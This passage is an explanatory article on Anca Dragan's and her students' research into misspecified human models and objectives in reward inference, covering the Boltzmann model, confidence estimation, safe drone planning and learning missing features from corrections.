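# Anca Dragan on misspecification in models of humans and objectives

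## How a system infers what a person wants, and where its assumptions can fail

Reward inference means estimating what a person wants from what they do or say. A robot arm does this when it changes its path after someone pushes it, as does a program that learns from people's choices between two answers. The designer always has to assume a range of things the person might want and a *human model*, which links what a person wants to how they behave. Real people never fit these assumptions exactly, and researchers call the mismatch *misspecification*. In the worst case, none of the answers the system considers is correct, so it reaches a wrong conclusion even from accurate observations.

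Anca Dragan, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has studied the problem with her students since the mid-2010s. In late 2023, after eight years as a professor, she took leave to become director for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She announced the move to fellow alignment researchers in *Optimized Misalignment* (Dragan, 2023). An undated profile by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Anca Dragan*, lists both posts. In October 2026, she and Popa presented Google's approach to safety and security for Gemini 4 Argon in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

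### From writing an objective to inferring it

An *objective* is what a person wants, written as a function that scores behaviour. It is called a reward when higher is better and a cost when lower is better. Roboticists traditionally wrote the objective by hand and focused on optimising it. That made sense while robots could barely pick up an object without hitting something, because everyone knew what the robot should do and the hard part was getting it to do it. As optimisation improved, the objective itself became the weak point. In the abstract of *What to optimize for*, a lecture at the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2025, Dragan recalled an intuition from graduate school that deciding what to optimise was a deeper and harder question than how to optimise it.

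The designer of a robot that carries coffee across a table might penalise long paths and collisions, then find that the robot swings the cup high over a laptop. The designer can add a penalty for height, but has to decide how large to make it. Few people could say how many seconds of delay they would accept to keep the cup a centimetre lower, though most could push the arm down to where they want it.

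The objective stays in the person's head, and the system treats the person's behaviour as evidence about it. A person can demonstrate the whole task, correct the robot partway through, compare two attempts or show examples of a finished goal. The system can even treat an objective that a designer has written down as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than as its definition. Much of this work is usually called *inverse reinforcement learning* because it reverses the ordinary problem. The system starts from behaviour and looks for an objective that would make that behaviour sensible.

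To keep the search manageable, the designer restricts it to a *hypothesis space*, the set of objectives the system can consider. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes robot-arm experiments in which the objective was a weighted sum of *features*, measured aspects of behaviour such as the cup's distance from the table. The robot adds up each feature over the whole path, multiplies each total by a weight and sums the results. It then learns what the person wants by learning the weights.

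### The Boltzmann model

Early inverse reinforcement learning assumed that people demonstrate a task perfectly. Anyone who has tried to guide an arm with seven joints will doubt that. The standard replacement is the *noisily rational* or *Boltzmann* model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but mistakes occur:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

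The value comes from the objective being considered. If the objective is a cost, β takes a minus sign so that lower-cost actions are more likely. The sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

The number β, the *confidence*, sets how closely actions are expected to follow the objective. At β = 0, the person picks at random. As β grows very large, the probability of the best action approaches 100%, and the model describes a perfect optimiser. If one of two routes is better by a single unit of value, the formula gives it a probability of 50% at β = 0, about 73% at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 5. When β is above 0, larger mistakes are less likely than smaller ones, which is most of the model's appeal.

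With only two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, a common way to turn people's choices between two chatbot answers into a reward. The mathematics for learning from a person's push on a robot arm is therefore nearly the same.

In the formula, only the product of β and value affects the probabilities, so a careless person with strong preferences and a careful person with weak ones can behave identically. Similarly, a person who reliably chooses what they like behaves the same way as a person with the opposite tastes who reliably chooses what they dislike. Observing their behaviour can't distinguish these two people, so the designer has to get the human model from somewhere else, and can get it wrong.

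### Which hypothesis is right, and whether any is

A system that uses this model usually assigns a probability to each possible objective rather than committing to one immediately. The probabilities it assigns before it sees any behaviour are called the *prior*. When the person acts, the system revises them by Bayesian updating. It multiplies each objective's prior probability by the probability that the Boltzmann model gives the action under that objective, then divides each result by the total so that the new probabilities add up to one.

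Suppose the coffee-carrying robot considers two objectives, keeping the cup low and keeping it upright, and finds them equally plausible. The person then pushes the arm straight down. That push has a probability of 0.6 if the person wants the cup low and 0.1 if the person wants it upright, so the robot now assigns 86% to "low" and 14% to "upright". It can lower the cup while still taking some care not to tilt it, and further pushes will sharpen the estimate. Keeping the whole distribution helps the robot avoid settling on one objective too soon, and for years this was the main answer to the worry that a robot might learn the wrong objective.

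It protects against much less than it seems to. Suppose that the person could have pushed in ten ways and chose one that makes little sense under either objective. Its probability is 0.001 if the person wanted the cup low and 0.0001 if the person wanted it upright. From equal priors, the update gives 0.001 ÷ 0.0011, or 91%, to "low" and 9% to "upright". The robot ends up more confident than it was after the sensible push, because dividing by the total discards how improbable the action was under both objectives, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.09 would have produced the same answer.

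More data does not help, because updating shifts probability toward the least bad candidate. A second push with the same probabilities takes "low" to 99%, and a third to 99.9%. The real objective, perhaps to keep the arm away from the person's face, is outside the hypothesis space, so its probability starts at zero and updating cannot raise it.

According to Bobu and colleagues, the fault arises because methods that track uncertainty estimate which hypothesis is correct but don't check whether any of them is. This distinction appears in most of the later work by Dragan's group. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a longer treatment, starts from the observation that when a person's input looks unlikely under every available hypothesis, the model is misspecified.

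A low probability has to be compared with chance, though, because if a person has a thousand equally good options, each has a probability of 0.001 even under the correct objective. In the example above there were ten options, so a person choosing at random would have made that push with a probability of 0.1. Under the better of the two objectives, the push was a hundred times less likely than that, which shows that neither objective fits.

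A system can make the comparison itself if it has a third hypothesis, "none of these", under which every push is equally likely. If that hypothesis starts with a prior of only 10% and the other two with 45% each, its probability rises to 95% after the strange push. In a related method, Dragan's group had the system estimate β instead of fixing it in advance, and treated a low estimate as a sign that the model explains the person badly.

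Bobu and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that a system can simply enlarge its hypothesis space until it contains the truth. Even a complex space may not cover everything a person might care about, and a system that keeps rebuilding the space from incoming data may overfit to whatever it saw last. They had stressed in the 2018 paper that the problem does not depend on hand-picked features, since any model will eventually encounter an action whose motive it cannot represent. That seems right but incomplete. A neural network that learns its own features can represent more motives than a list of three, but a larger set of objectives does not correct a faulty account of how people choose among their options.

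### Where the assumptions can fail

The formula is a useful map of the possible errors, because each part of it encodes a separate belief about the person.

The values may omit a goal or an obstacle. Suppose an office delivery robot has only two destinations on its list, the door and the printer, and predicts that a person crossing the room is heading for one of them. The person is going to open a window and walks around a puddle missing from the robot's map, so the robot interprets every step as a strange way of reaching the door.

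The system's assumptions may also leave out a feature that matters to the person. Bobu and colleagues describe a person who pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to their body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it has one for distance from the table, which the push also changed. It therefore infers that the person wants the arm nearer the table and moves it there. Leaving out a feature amounts to fixing its weight at zero, which is a strong claim about the person that the designer may not have intended.

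The sum in the formula's denominator runs over the *choice set*, the options the system assumes the person chose from. An assistant might see someone take the stairs to the sixth floor and infer that they like stairs, without knowing that the lift was out of order. If the lift had been working, the probability of taking the stairs might have been 0.9 for a person who likes stairs and 0.1 for one who doesn't. Starting from equal priors, the assistant would conclude with 90% probability that the person likes stairs. But the stairs were the only option, so both probabilities are 1 and the estimate should have stayed at 50%. The assistant observed the behaviour and scored the stairs correctly, and its only mistake was to include the lift in the choice set.

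Lastly, people may not choose the way the exponential describes. Someone looking for a plumber may click the first name on the page because it is first. A system using the Boltzmann model treats the click as evidence that this plumber is better than the others, and after a hundred similar clicks it assigns that conclusion a probability close to one. The random mistakes that the model allows for tend to cancel out as observations accumulate, but habits and biases push choices in the same direction every time. Dragan, who has used the model throughout her career, said in her 2023 talk that it is wrong, though sometimes useful.

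In practice the errors overlap. Someone who never noticed the lift could be described as having fewer options or as choosing badly, and the designer may have some freedom to decide which.

### Two precursors from 2017

Concern about misspecification predates these experiments. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans described the problem in a 2017 essay, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Machine learning is good at predicting things that somebody can later check, but a person's values are a hidden variable in the model, and a model can predict behaviour well while getting them wrong. Steinhardt and Evans pointed to several sources of error. A system may be mistaken about which actions were open to a person or what the person knew, and it may fail to account for human biases or long-term plans. People often accept unpleasant steps for a later benefit, so a system that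 looked only at the steps might conclude that a student enjoys revising for exams.

The same year, in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Stuart Russell compared a robot that follows a person's orders literally with one that treats the orders as evidence of what the person wants and acts on its estimate. They proved that the second robot can always do better if the person sometimes gives a poor order. This supports inference over obedience, but it depends on the robot having the right model, because a robot that overrules its owner based on a bad model can do worse than one that obeys. They also examined how the robot's performance declines when it is wrong about which features the person cares about or how rational the person is.

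They proposed a compromise in which robots decide for themselves when to follow an order but err on the side of obedience. They also made a first attempt at having the robot detect that its model was wrong. A robot that detected something missing from its model, even without knowing what, could defer to the person until it had a better model.

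## Predicting where a person will walk when the model is incomplete

When its model looks wrong, a robot that takes orders can defer to its owner, and a drone crossing a room where someone is walking can keep further away from them. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, including Dragan, built a planner that does this for a small quadcopter in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018). The robot predicts a walker's path, compares the prediction with what the walker does next, and leaves more room when the two disagree.

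Researchers traditionally call β the rationality coefficient, and a low value describes a person who acts almost at random. Fisac and colleagues' main idea was to treat β instead as a measure of how reliable the robot's model currently is. Someone who steps around spilled coffee is behaving sensibly, but the robot's model doesn't include the coffee. The arithmetic is the same under both interpretations. But a person's rationality sounds like a fixed trait, whereas a model can work well for ten seconds and then fail, so the robot has to keep re-estimating β.

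### From footsteps to a prediction

The robot assumes that the walker wants to reach a known goal by the shortest route, so it scores each possible step by the distance the walker would cover in total:

value of a step = −(length of the step) − (straight-line distance from there to the goal)

The Boltzmann formula turns these values into probabilities, given β. Since the robot doesn't know β, it assigns a probability to each of about ten possible values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale. It updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule after each step it observes.

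A simplified example has two values of β and two possible steps. The goal is 5 m away, and the walker moves 1 m either straight towards it or directly sideways. The straight step has a value of −1 − 4 = −5. The sideways step leaves the walker √26 ≈ 5.10 m from the goal, so its value is −6.10. The robot starts with equal belief in β = 10 and β = 0.05.

| Observed step | Probability if β = 10 | Probability if β = 0.05 | Belief in β = 10 afterwards |
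| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 0.99998 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Sideways | 0.00002 | 0.49 | 0.00003 |

One sideways step almost eliminates the confident hypothesis, because a walker with β = 10 almost never steps sideways. A straight step barely supports that hypothesis, since a nearly random walker also goes straight about half the time. The two-step example exaggerates this difference. With more directions to choose from, a random walker would go straight less often, so a straight step would be stronger evidence.

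After the sideways step, each straight step roughly doubles the odds in favour of β = 10. Without a correction, the walker would need about sixteen straight steps to bring the belief in β = 10 back above one half, and would reach the goal long before that. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues therefore let the probabilities drift slowly back towards equality, which gives older steps less weight. If the drift moved the belief a tenth of the way towards equality before each step (a figure chosen here for illustration), four straight steps would be enough.

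To predict the walker's position, the robot starts from where the walker is now and uses the step probabilities to work out where the first step could lead, then where a second step could lead from each of those places, and so on. It does this for each β and averages the results, weighted by how likely it currently thinks each β is. The prediction is a narrow streak towards the goal when high values of β dominate, and a broad cloud around the walker when low values do. The cloud contains no information about the coffee or which way the walker will go around it.

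The same update can cover several possible goals, with a probability for each combination of goal and β. If the walker heads for a goal that isn't on the list, no listed goal explains the steps well, so the low values of β gain probability.

### From a prediction to a flight path

The quadcopter also has to allow for its own errors. Its planner treats it as a point that can change velocity instantly, but the real machine has inertia, and air currents push it around. An existing method called FaSTrack calculates in advance how far the machine could stray from any planned path, assuming the worst disturbance within set limits, and supplies a controller that keeps it within that distance. This gives a *tracking-error bound*, a box around each planned position that is guaranteed to contain the real quadcopter as long as the flight model and the limits hold.

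For each moment on a candidate path, the planner adds up the probability that the walker will be close enough to collide with a quadcopter anywhere in the box. It rejects the planned position if the total exceeds 1% and otherwise continues the search. While the quadcopter flies the chosen path, the planner keeps producing new paths from updated predictions. Fisac and colleagues called the combination a probabilistic safety certificate because it joins a worst-case guarantee about the quadcopter to a probability about the walker.

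### What the recorded walks showed

To test the method, they recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three set-ups and replayed each one against a simulated quadcopter. They compared the adaptive robot with one that kept β at 0.05 and one that kept it at 10. They measured safety by the smallest horizontal distance between walker and quadcopter, and efficiency by the quadcopter's travel time.

In the first set-up, people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew, with nothing in the way. All three robots did about equally well on both measures. Fisac and colleagues had expected the low-confidence robot to be slower, but it wasn't.

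The second set-up added a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's model. The adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance from the walker, while both fixed robots came closer. The adaptive robot also reached its destination sooner than either of them.

In the third, people walked in a triangle, to two goals on the robot's list and then back to the start, which was not on the list. The three methods kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot finished several seconds faster than the others.

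Adapting β made the robot safer in one of the three set-ups, which had 16 recorded walks around one spill. The fixed baselines of 0.05 and 10 were also extreme, and the experiment didn't include a value such as 1, which might have been harder to beat. The results support the more modest claim that estimating β does little harm when the model is right and can help when it is wrong.

The low-confidence robot came closer to people in the coffee test, which is odd because lower confidence is supposed to make it more cautious. One possible reason is the 1% threshold. The test room was a square with sides of 3.66 m, and the no-fly zone around the walker was a square with sides of 0.3 m. If low confidence spread the prediction evenly over the whole floor, any given square of that size would contain the walker with a probability of only 0.7%, and the planner would accept it. The tracking-error box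 enlarges the square and may push the probability back over 1%, so this may not be what happened. Still, the calculation shows that a vaguer prediction can lead this kind of planner to pass closer to people.

### How far the safety guarantee goes

Fisac and colleagues promised paths that would be collision-free "with arbitrarily high probability", but acknowledged that this probability comes from the robot's prediction of the walker. If the robot predicts a 0.5% chance of a person stepping somewhere that people actually step 10% of the time, it will fly there and the safety guarantee will be wrong. Estimating β makes this less likely, but β can only widen or narrow the prediction, so the person's actual path may still be one to which the model assigns a low probability.

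The planner tends to underestimate the risk of collision. It checks each moment separately and takes the highest risk at any one moment as the risk of the whole path. It would accept a path with ten moments of 0.9% risk each, although the total chance of a collision could be anything from 0.9% to 9%, depending on how much the risks overlap. Fisac and colleagues chose this shortcut because an exact calculation would have been too slow. Treating the moments as independent would have been unrealistic, since a person's position now largely determines where they will be a moment later.

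Timing is a more basic problem, because the robot only learns about the coffee when the walker first sidesteps. Before that, the walker heads straight for the goal, which raises the robot's confidence and narrows its prediction. The robot is therefore most confident just as the walker reaches the spill.

In response to the worry about optimism, Fisac and colleagues argued that the robot replans continually, so it can change course as the estimated risk rises and before a collision occurs. In their own example, though, the planner limited the quadcopter to 0.25 m/s in each direction while the person walked at about 1 m/s. In the second after a sidestep, the person covers a metre, while the quadcopter can plan to move only 25 cm along each axis. Replanning helps if the two are still some distance apart, but much less if the earlier, confident plan has already brought them close together.

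The method also assumes that the walker doesn't react to the robot. The paper argues that this is realistic for small drones that stay out of people's way, and that a walker who avoids the drone only makes things safer. That is often true, but two parties avoiding each other can still collide, as when two people meet in a corridor and step to the same side. The recorded walks couldn't test this because recorded walkers can't react to the robot.

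A longer paper by the same team, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), worded the claim more carefully, saying that the paths are, "to a good approximation", collision-free with a probability the user chooses. It also connected the method to *reachability analysis*, which calculates every position a moving person or machine could reach in a given time.

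In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) used reachability to rely less on exact probabilities. They tested a case where a person walks midway between the only two goals in the robot's model. A standard Bayesian predictor that did not estimate β assigned too little probability to the space straight ahead, and the simulated robot hit the person. Their alternative discards steps to which the model assigns very low probability and treats the rest as equally possible, which gives the robot a larger area to avoid. It predicted that the person might walk straight ahead, and the robot stayed clear.

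They also calculated how long a robot might take to recover its trust. Starting from a 90% belief that a person is moving at random, it needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90% sure that the person is walking straight. The shorter time is for someone who walks perfectly straight, and the longer one for someone who keeps veering about 15 degrees off.

### Several people, and people who react

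Jointly predicting the paths of several people quickly becomes too slow, because each person's path depends on everyone else's. In *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018) predicted each person separately and relied on β to compensate for the resulting error. When two volunteers had to walk around each other, their movements stopped fitting the model, the predictions spread out, and one of the two quadcopters waited for a person to pass. The approach also worked in a simulation with ten people and five robots.

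Using β to cover for a known gap in the model has a drawback, which Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) measured for cars in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*. Their robot car had a safety monitor that took over when a crash might become unavoidable. The monitor modelled the other driver as either leading or following, and estimated both the role and β. They tested the monitor in a simulated roundabout, removing one part at a time.

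When the driver was distracted and ignoring the robot car, the monitor without β still relied on its model of the driver, and a quarter of the encounters ended in a collision. With β but no model of interaction, there were no collisions. But with a cooperative driver, this monitor took over about five times as often as the full version, and slightly more often than one that guarded against every possible manoeuvre. A model without interaction predicts a driver who slows down to let the robot in as poorly as one who isn't paying attention, so confidence in the model drops and the robot treats the courteous driver as a dangerous one.

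The idea also works with predictors that don't use the Boltzmann formula. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applied it to a neural network that forecasts how cars will move, widening the forecast when confidence fell. In a simulation where another car made an unexpected U-turn, the robot car detected the possible collision two seconds earlier than it did without the confidence estimate, and stopped in time.

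### Recent tests and alternatives

Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, ran the β method on a graphics processor and updated the prediction for one person about 125 times a second. They sent a wheeled robot through a room with up to five people walking between goals. The robot became too cautious around several people because the predictions filled most of the free space. They fixed this partly by ruling out sudden fast movements by anyone standing still, a new assumption about people that could be wrong.

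They also saw near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and the people. Faster computing had shortened the delay between a person's unexpected step and the robot's response, but some mismatches that β is meant to detect still went undetected. People also often changed course in response to the robot, which made them harder to predict.

Other researchers use a record of past errors instead of a model of rationality. *Conformal prediction* puts a margin around each forecast, based on how far earlier forecasts missed. The margins can be miscalibrated if the robot changes how people move. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) raises this problem with margins fixed in advance from recordings or simulations without the robot, and proposes recalculating them with simulated people who respond to the robot's current plan.

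In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) adjust the margins while the robot is moving. They argue that a misspecified model can invalidate the uncertainty regions of earlier planners, including confidence-aware ones. Their robot sets a target miss rate, then widens its margin after each miss and narrows it after each accurate forecast. With a target of 10%, the basic update widens the margin nine times as much as it narrows it. The robot then checks its planned path against the margins, tries slower or turning alternatives if the path fails, and brakes if none of them passes.

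This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on why people walk as they do. Over a long run, the share of moments when the robot is too close to someone stays below the sum of the target rate, a term that shrinks over time, and the share of moments when the robot lost track of a person or found no action that passed the check. But the guarantee applies to the long-run average, not to the next step, and the margin still widens only after a forecast has missed.

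## Corrections and demonstrations that no known objective explains

A walker who steps around a coffee spill makes a robot's predictions wrong for a few seconds. Misreading a correction has a longer effect, because it changes the objective the robot pursues from then on. In the 2018 example from Bobu and colleagues, a person pushes a robot arm away from their body, and the arm learns to move closer to the table instead.

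The push itself gives evidence of the mistake. Someone who wanted the arm lower would have pushed it down, but this person pushed it mostly sideways and lowered it only slightly. Bobu and colleagues assume that people correct a robot with as little effort as they can. If a much smaller push would have had the same effect on the features in the robot's model, the person probably meant to change something else. They called such a push "irrelevant" in 2018 and "poorly explained" in the 2020 journal version, which repeats the experiments on corrections and adds new ones on demonstrations.

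### Measuring wasted effort

When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and calculates how much each feature changes. It then searches for the smallest push that would have produced the same changes. If u is the actual push and u* the smallest one, the estimate of β is:

β = k ÷ (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here ‖u‖² is the squared size of the push, k is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary, and λ sets how heavily the model counts effort. The formula comes from finding the β that would make the observed push most probable if the person had chosen among all pushes with the same effect on the features.

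Suppose k = 2, λ = 1 and height is the robot's only feature. A push has a downward part and a sideways part, and the smallest push with the same effect on height is the downward part alone. The difference in the formula is then the sideways part squared. β is 1 when the sideways part is 1, and about 0.04 when it is 4.9.

The downward part of the push cancels out, so β measures the absolute amount of wasted force. A downward push of 10 and one of 0.1 get the same β if each has a sideways component of 1, although only the first looks like an attempt to lower the arm.

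A β of 0.04 means little until the robot has something to compare it with. Bobu and colleagues therefore recorded pushes where they knew whether the robot had the right feature, and worked out how often each value of β occurred with and without it. If a β of 0.04 is nine times as common among unexplained pushes, and the robot starts with even odds, it gives the push a 10% chance of being explained. That probability, p, then scales the change in the feature's weight:

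new weight = old weight − α × p × (change in the feature)

The number α sets how fast the robot learns. If α is 0.1 and the push reduces the path's total height by 5, a robot that trusts every push (p = 1) raises the penalty on height by 0.5. With p = 0.1, it raises the penalty by only 0.05. This example is slightly simplified, since the full rule also adjusts p for how well the change in features fits each explanation. People often disturb several features by accident, so the robot estimates β for each feature separately.

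### Testing it on real pushes

The calibration data came from 12 people, who each corrected a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup. Bobu and colleagues asked them to change the arm's height, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The arm did not learn during these trials. The researchers later calculated what β would have been for robots with different sets of features, so the same push could count as explained for one robot and unexplained for another.

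On average, β was significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). It stayed close to zero for unexplained pushes but varied widely for explained ones, because some people correct a robot more skilfully than others. A clumsy push on a known feature can therefore look like a push about something unknown, in which case the robot learns too little from it. The unexplained pushes also changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that treated every push as explained would have learned something false.

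To collect unexplained pushes, the researchers had to choose the missing features themselves. A push about a feature no designer thought of might waste effort in a different way, which would make the calibration inaccurate.

They next ran a user study in which 12 people corrected the arm while it was learning. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the necessary feature in one task and lacked it in the other. In a two-by-two design, every participant worked with both a robot that trusted all pushes and one that estimated β. Participants saw the faulty path and the correct one first.

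Regret here was the gap between the features of the robot's path and those of the correct path. When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β significantly reduced regret (p = 0.001). Estimating β made no significant difference when the robot had the feature (p = 0.9991). That result gives no sign that the extra caution did harm, though with only 12 people it does not prove that the two robots learn equally well.

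Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the cautious robot (p = 0.0046), such as effects of their own corrections that they had to undo. They did not rate it significantly higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That makes sense because a robot with no feature for the cup's angle can't learn to hold it upright. Estimating β only stops the robot from needlessly changing its height.

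### Learning from whole demonstrations

A robot learning from a complete demonstration can do a slower, more thorough calculation because nobody is waiting for it to respond to a push. Bobu and colleagues gave it a *joint belief*, a probability for every combination of objective and β. They used 19 objectives and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, for 171 combinations. Since the arm could take infinitely many paths, they approximated the denominator of the Boltzmann formula with 1,500 sampled paths.

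If β is fixed, a demonstration that no known objective explains well still pushes the robot towards the one that fits best. A robot with a joint belief over β and the objective can explain the demonstration by a low β instead. When β is close to zero, the model treats all paths as almost equally likely under any objective, so the demonstration raises the probability of a low β and barely changes the robot's beliefs about what the person wants.

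This works only if the weights have a fixed length. Weights of 3 and 4 with β = 1 give the same probabilities as weights of 0.6 and 0.8 with β = 5. Without a fixed length, the robot could account for a confusing demonstration by shrinking the weights instead of lowering β, and nobody could compare β between objectives. Bobu and colleagues therefore scaled each set of weights so that their squares add up to one, as with 0.6 and 0.8.

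They tested this with 12 people who guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a position above a table, passing a laptop on the way. The robot could account for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

When participants tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations each gave the robot high confidence in the correct objective. The other two came too close to the laptop. The robot still found the correct objective from all 12 together, but with a β of about 1, compared with about 100 for one good demonstration.

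When participants instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, the robot had no feature that captured this. It spread its belief almost evenly over all the objectives at the lowest values of β, as its designers wanted.

Keeping the cup close to the table was harder to teach, even though the robot had a feature for it. The feature added up the cup's height over the whole path, so the ideal path dropped straight to the table and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead, so a single demonstration looked noisy to the robot, and it needed all 12 to infer the correct objective. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people act.

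### When the wrong feature fits

The remaining test exposed a more serious failure. Participants again kept the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position, where some paths that avoided the body also avoided the laptop. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop, because the two features were correlated and its model included only the laptop.

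Bobu and colleagues consider this inference reasonable, since the robot would still do the task well using the other feature. But that works only while the laptop stays where it is. If someone moves the laptop to the far side of the table, the robot will steer away from it and perhaps towards the person.

Other participants took a shorter path that ignored the laptop, and the robot had low confidence in every objective. Combining all 12 demonstrations kept confidence low but left the laptop objective slightly ahead.

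A larger hypothesis space makes this kind of error more likely. Suppose the robot from the earlier example gains a second feature, distance from a laptop, which changes only when the arm moves sideways. A person pushes the arm 4.9 sideways to get it away from their body, and 1 downward by accident. For height, β is still 0.04. For the laptop, only the downward 1 is wasted, so β is 1, and the robot learns to avoid the laptop. The robot would have done better with height as its only feature, because it would have learned almost nothing from the push.

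Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem with detecting misspecification in expressive hypothesis spaces, where some objective may always fit a single demonstration. They recommend collecting more data, with more variety. The laptop may explain one path but is less likely to explain paths from many starting positions. A system that can represent more objectives needs more demonstrations before it can tell that none of those objectives fits.

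### Ignoring the input or asking about it

A robot with a low β still has to decide what to do. Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistant working near someone could dismiss the input and continue its task, while a robot carrying an object with a person could stop and ask. A robot could also continue planning but prioritize the parts of the task it is most confident about.

The user study tested a graded form of dismissal, in which the robot makes a smaller update. This prevents the robot from getting worse, but the arm is still too close to the person who pushed it away, and they will probably push again.

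Asking is more useful if the robot has some idea what to ask about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks at how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. If the cup is upright every time but passes the laptop at varying distances, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup level to attend to it. The paper gives each feature its own β to represent the attention the person paid to it. The demonstrations alone can't show whether this β or the feature's weight is near zero.

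The robot therefore names the feature, for example by saying it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. It uses the new demonstrations mainly for the named feature and the original ones for the rest.

In a study with 12 people and a real arm, this improved the robot's behaviour by 2.1% of the range between the worst and best available paths. Extra demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 1.8%, and those given after watching the robot's own attempt by 1.6%. The type of request had a small but statistically significant effect (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001).

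Most of the gain seems to come from the weighting. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three sets of demonstrations, the differences were no longer significant. In practice, though, a robot that hasn't asked about a feature has no good reason to assume that the person was attending to it. The researchers also ensured that the robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether it could identify that feature from people's own demonstrations.

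*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) extends the approach to preference queries, using the detected gaps to revise the robot's prior and direct people's attention. Both methods assume the feature is already among the robot's candidates, so neither would lead the robot to ask about distance from a person's body if it had no such feature.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot responds to a low β by asking the person to teach it the missing feature. The person gives it several *feature traces*, movements that start where the feature is strong and end where it is absent. To teach the robot to avoid a laptop, they place the arm above the laptop and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance, then repeat in other directions.

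Each trace supplies many training examples. A neural network learns the feature from pairs of positions, assuming that the earlier position in a trace has the higher value. The traces averaged 39 positions, and a trace of that length contains 741 pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410 pairs, plus 90 more that train the network to value all starting points alike and all end points alike. The robot then adds the feature with a weight of zero and returns to the original correction, which it can now use to learn the weight.

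In three tasks with a missing feature, an expert's traces on a real robot arm produced an objective closer to the true one than the one a neural network learned from full demonstrations, at every amount of data tested. Twelve other people taught three features in simulation, using ten traces per feature. Their results were far better than an untrained network's and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.0964).

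All 12 participants had technical backgrounds, and Bobu and colleagues told them which feature to teach. Outside a study, the person would first have to work out what had bothered them. Some concerns, such as comfort, are also hard to convey by moving an arm. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer version of the work, adds a setting where the person teaches every feature before demonstrating the task. The robot then doesn't have to detect that a feature is missing, but the person has to know in advance every feature that matters.

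People may find it easier to tell a robot what they want than to show it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, a system that learns features from typed corrections. If someone types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model judges whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes code to measure it. It can also broaden the feature from laptops to all electronics, and remove features that seem irrelevant.

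In seven kinds of simulated navigation problem, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A system that could only add features scored 0.59 when the problem required broadening an existing one. Twelve people who corrected a simulated arm rated FLEX significantly better than the add-only system at understanding their intent (p = 0.006), though the researchers had chosen the preferences that the participants taught.

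FLEX uses the language model's common sense, rather than β, to decide whether a feature is missing. Its developers acknowledge that this fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For example, someone might want coffee kept away from a laptop because it is borrowed, but not mind coffee near the old phone beside it.

Correlated features remain a problem when learning depends on β. If the robot confidently attributes a push to the laptop, β stays high and the robot never asks for a trace. Traces can be ambiguous too, because moving an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from whatever is beside the laptop.

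In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose that the person move objects in a virtual scene instead of correcting the robot's movement. The robot repeats the same movement until the person has arranged the scene so that the movement is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, only its position can explain why the movement became acceptable.

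Ngui and colleagues tested this with a cup beside the laptop. When the traces moved the arm, all their models learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the traces moved the laptop instead, a model that received each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned roughly the right area. Two other models marked too large an area, and the original feature-trace method failed to connect the feature with the laptop. The researchers made all the traces themselves and have not yet studied when people would choose to move the laptop rather than the arm.

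## Errors the system does not notice: wrong options and wrong models of choice

Estimating β does not help a robot notice a wrong objective when that objective explains a person's behaviour well. This happened when the laptop seemed to explain why people kept a cup away from their bodies. It can also happen when the robot is wrong about the choice set, the options the person had.

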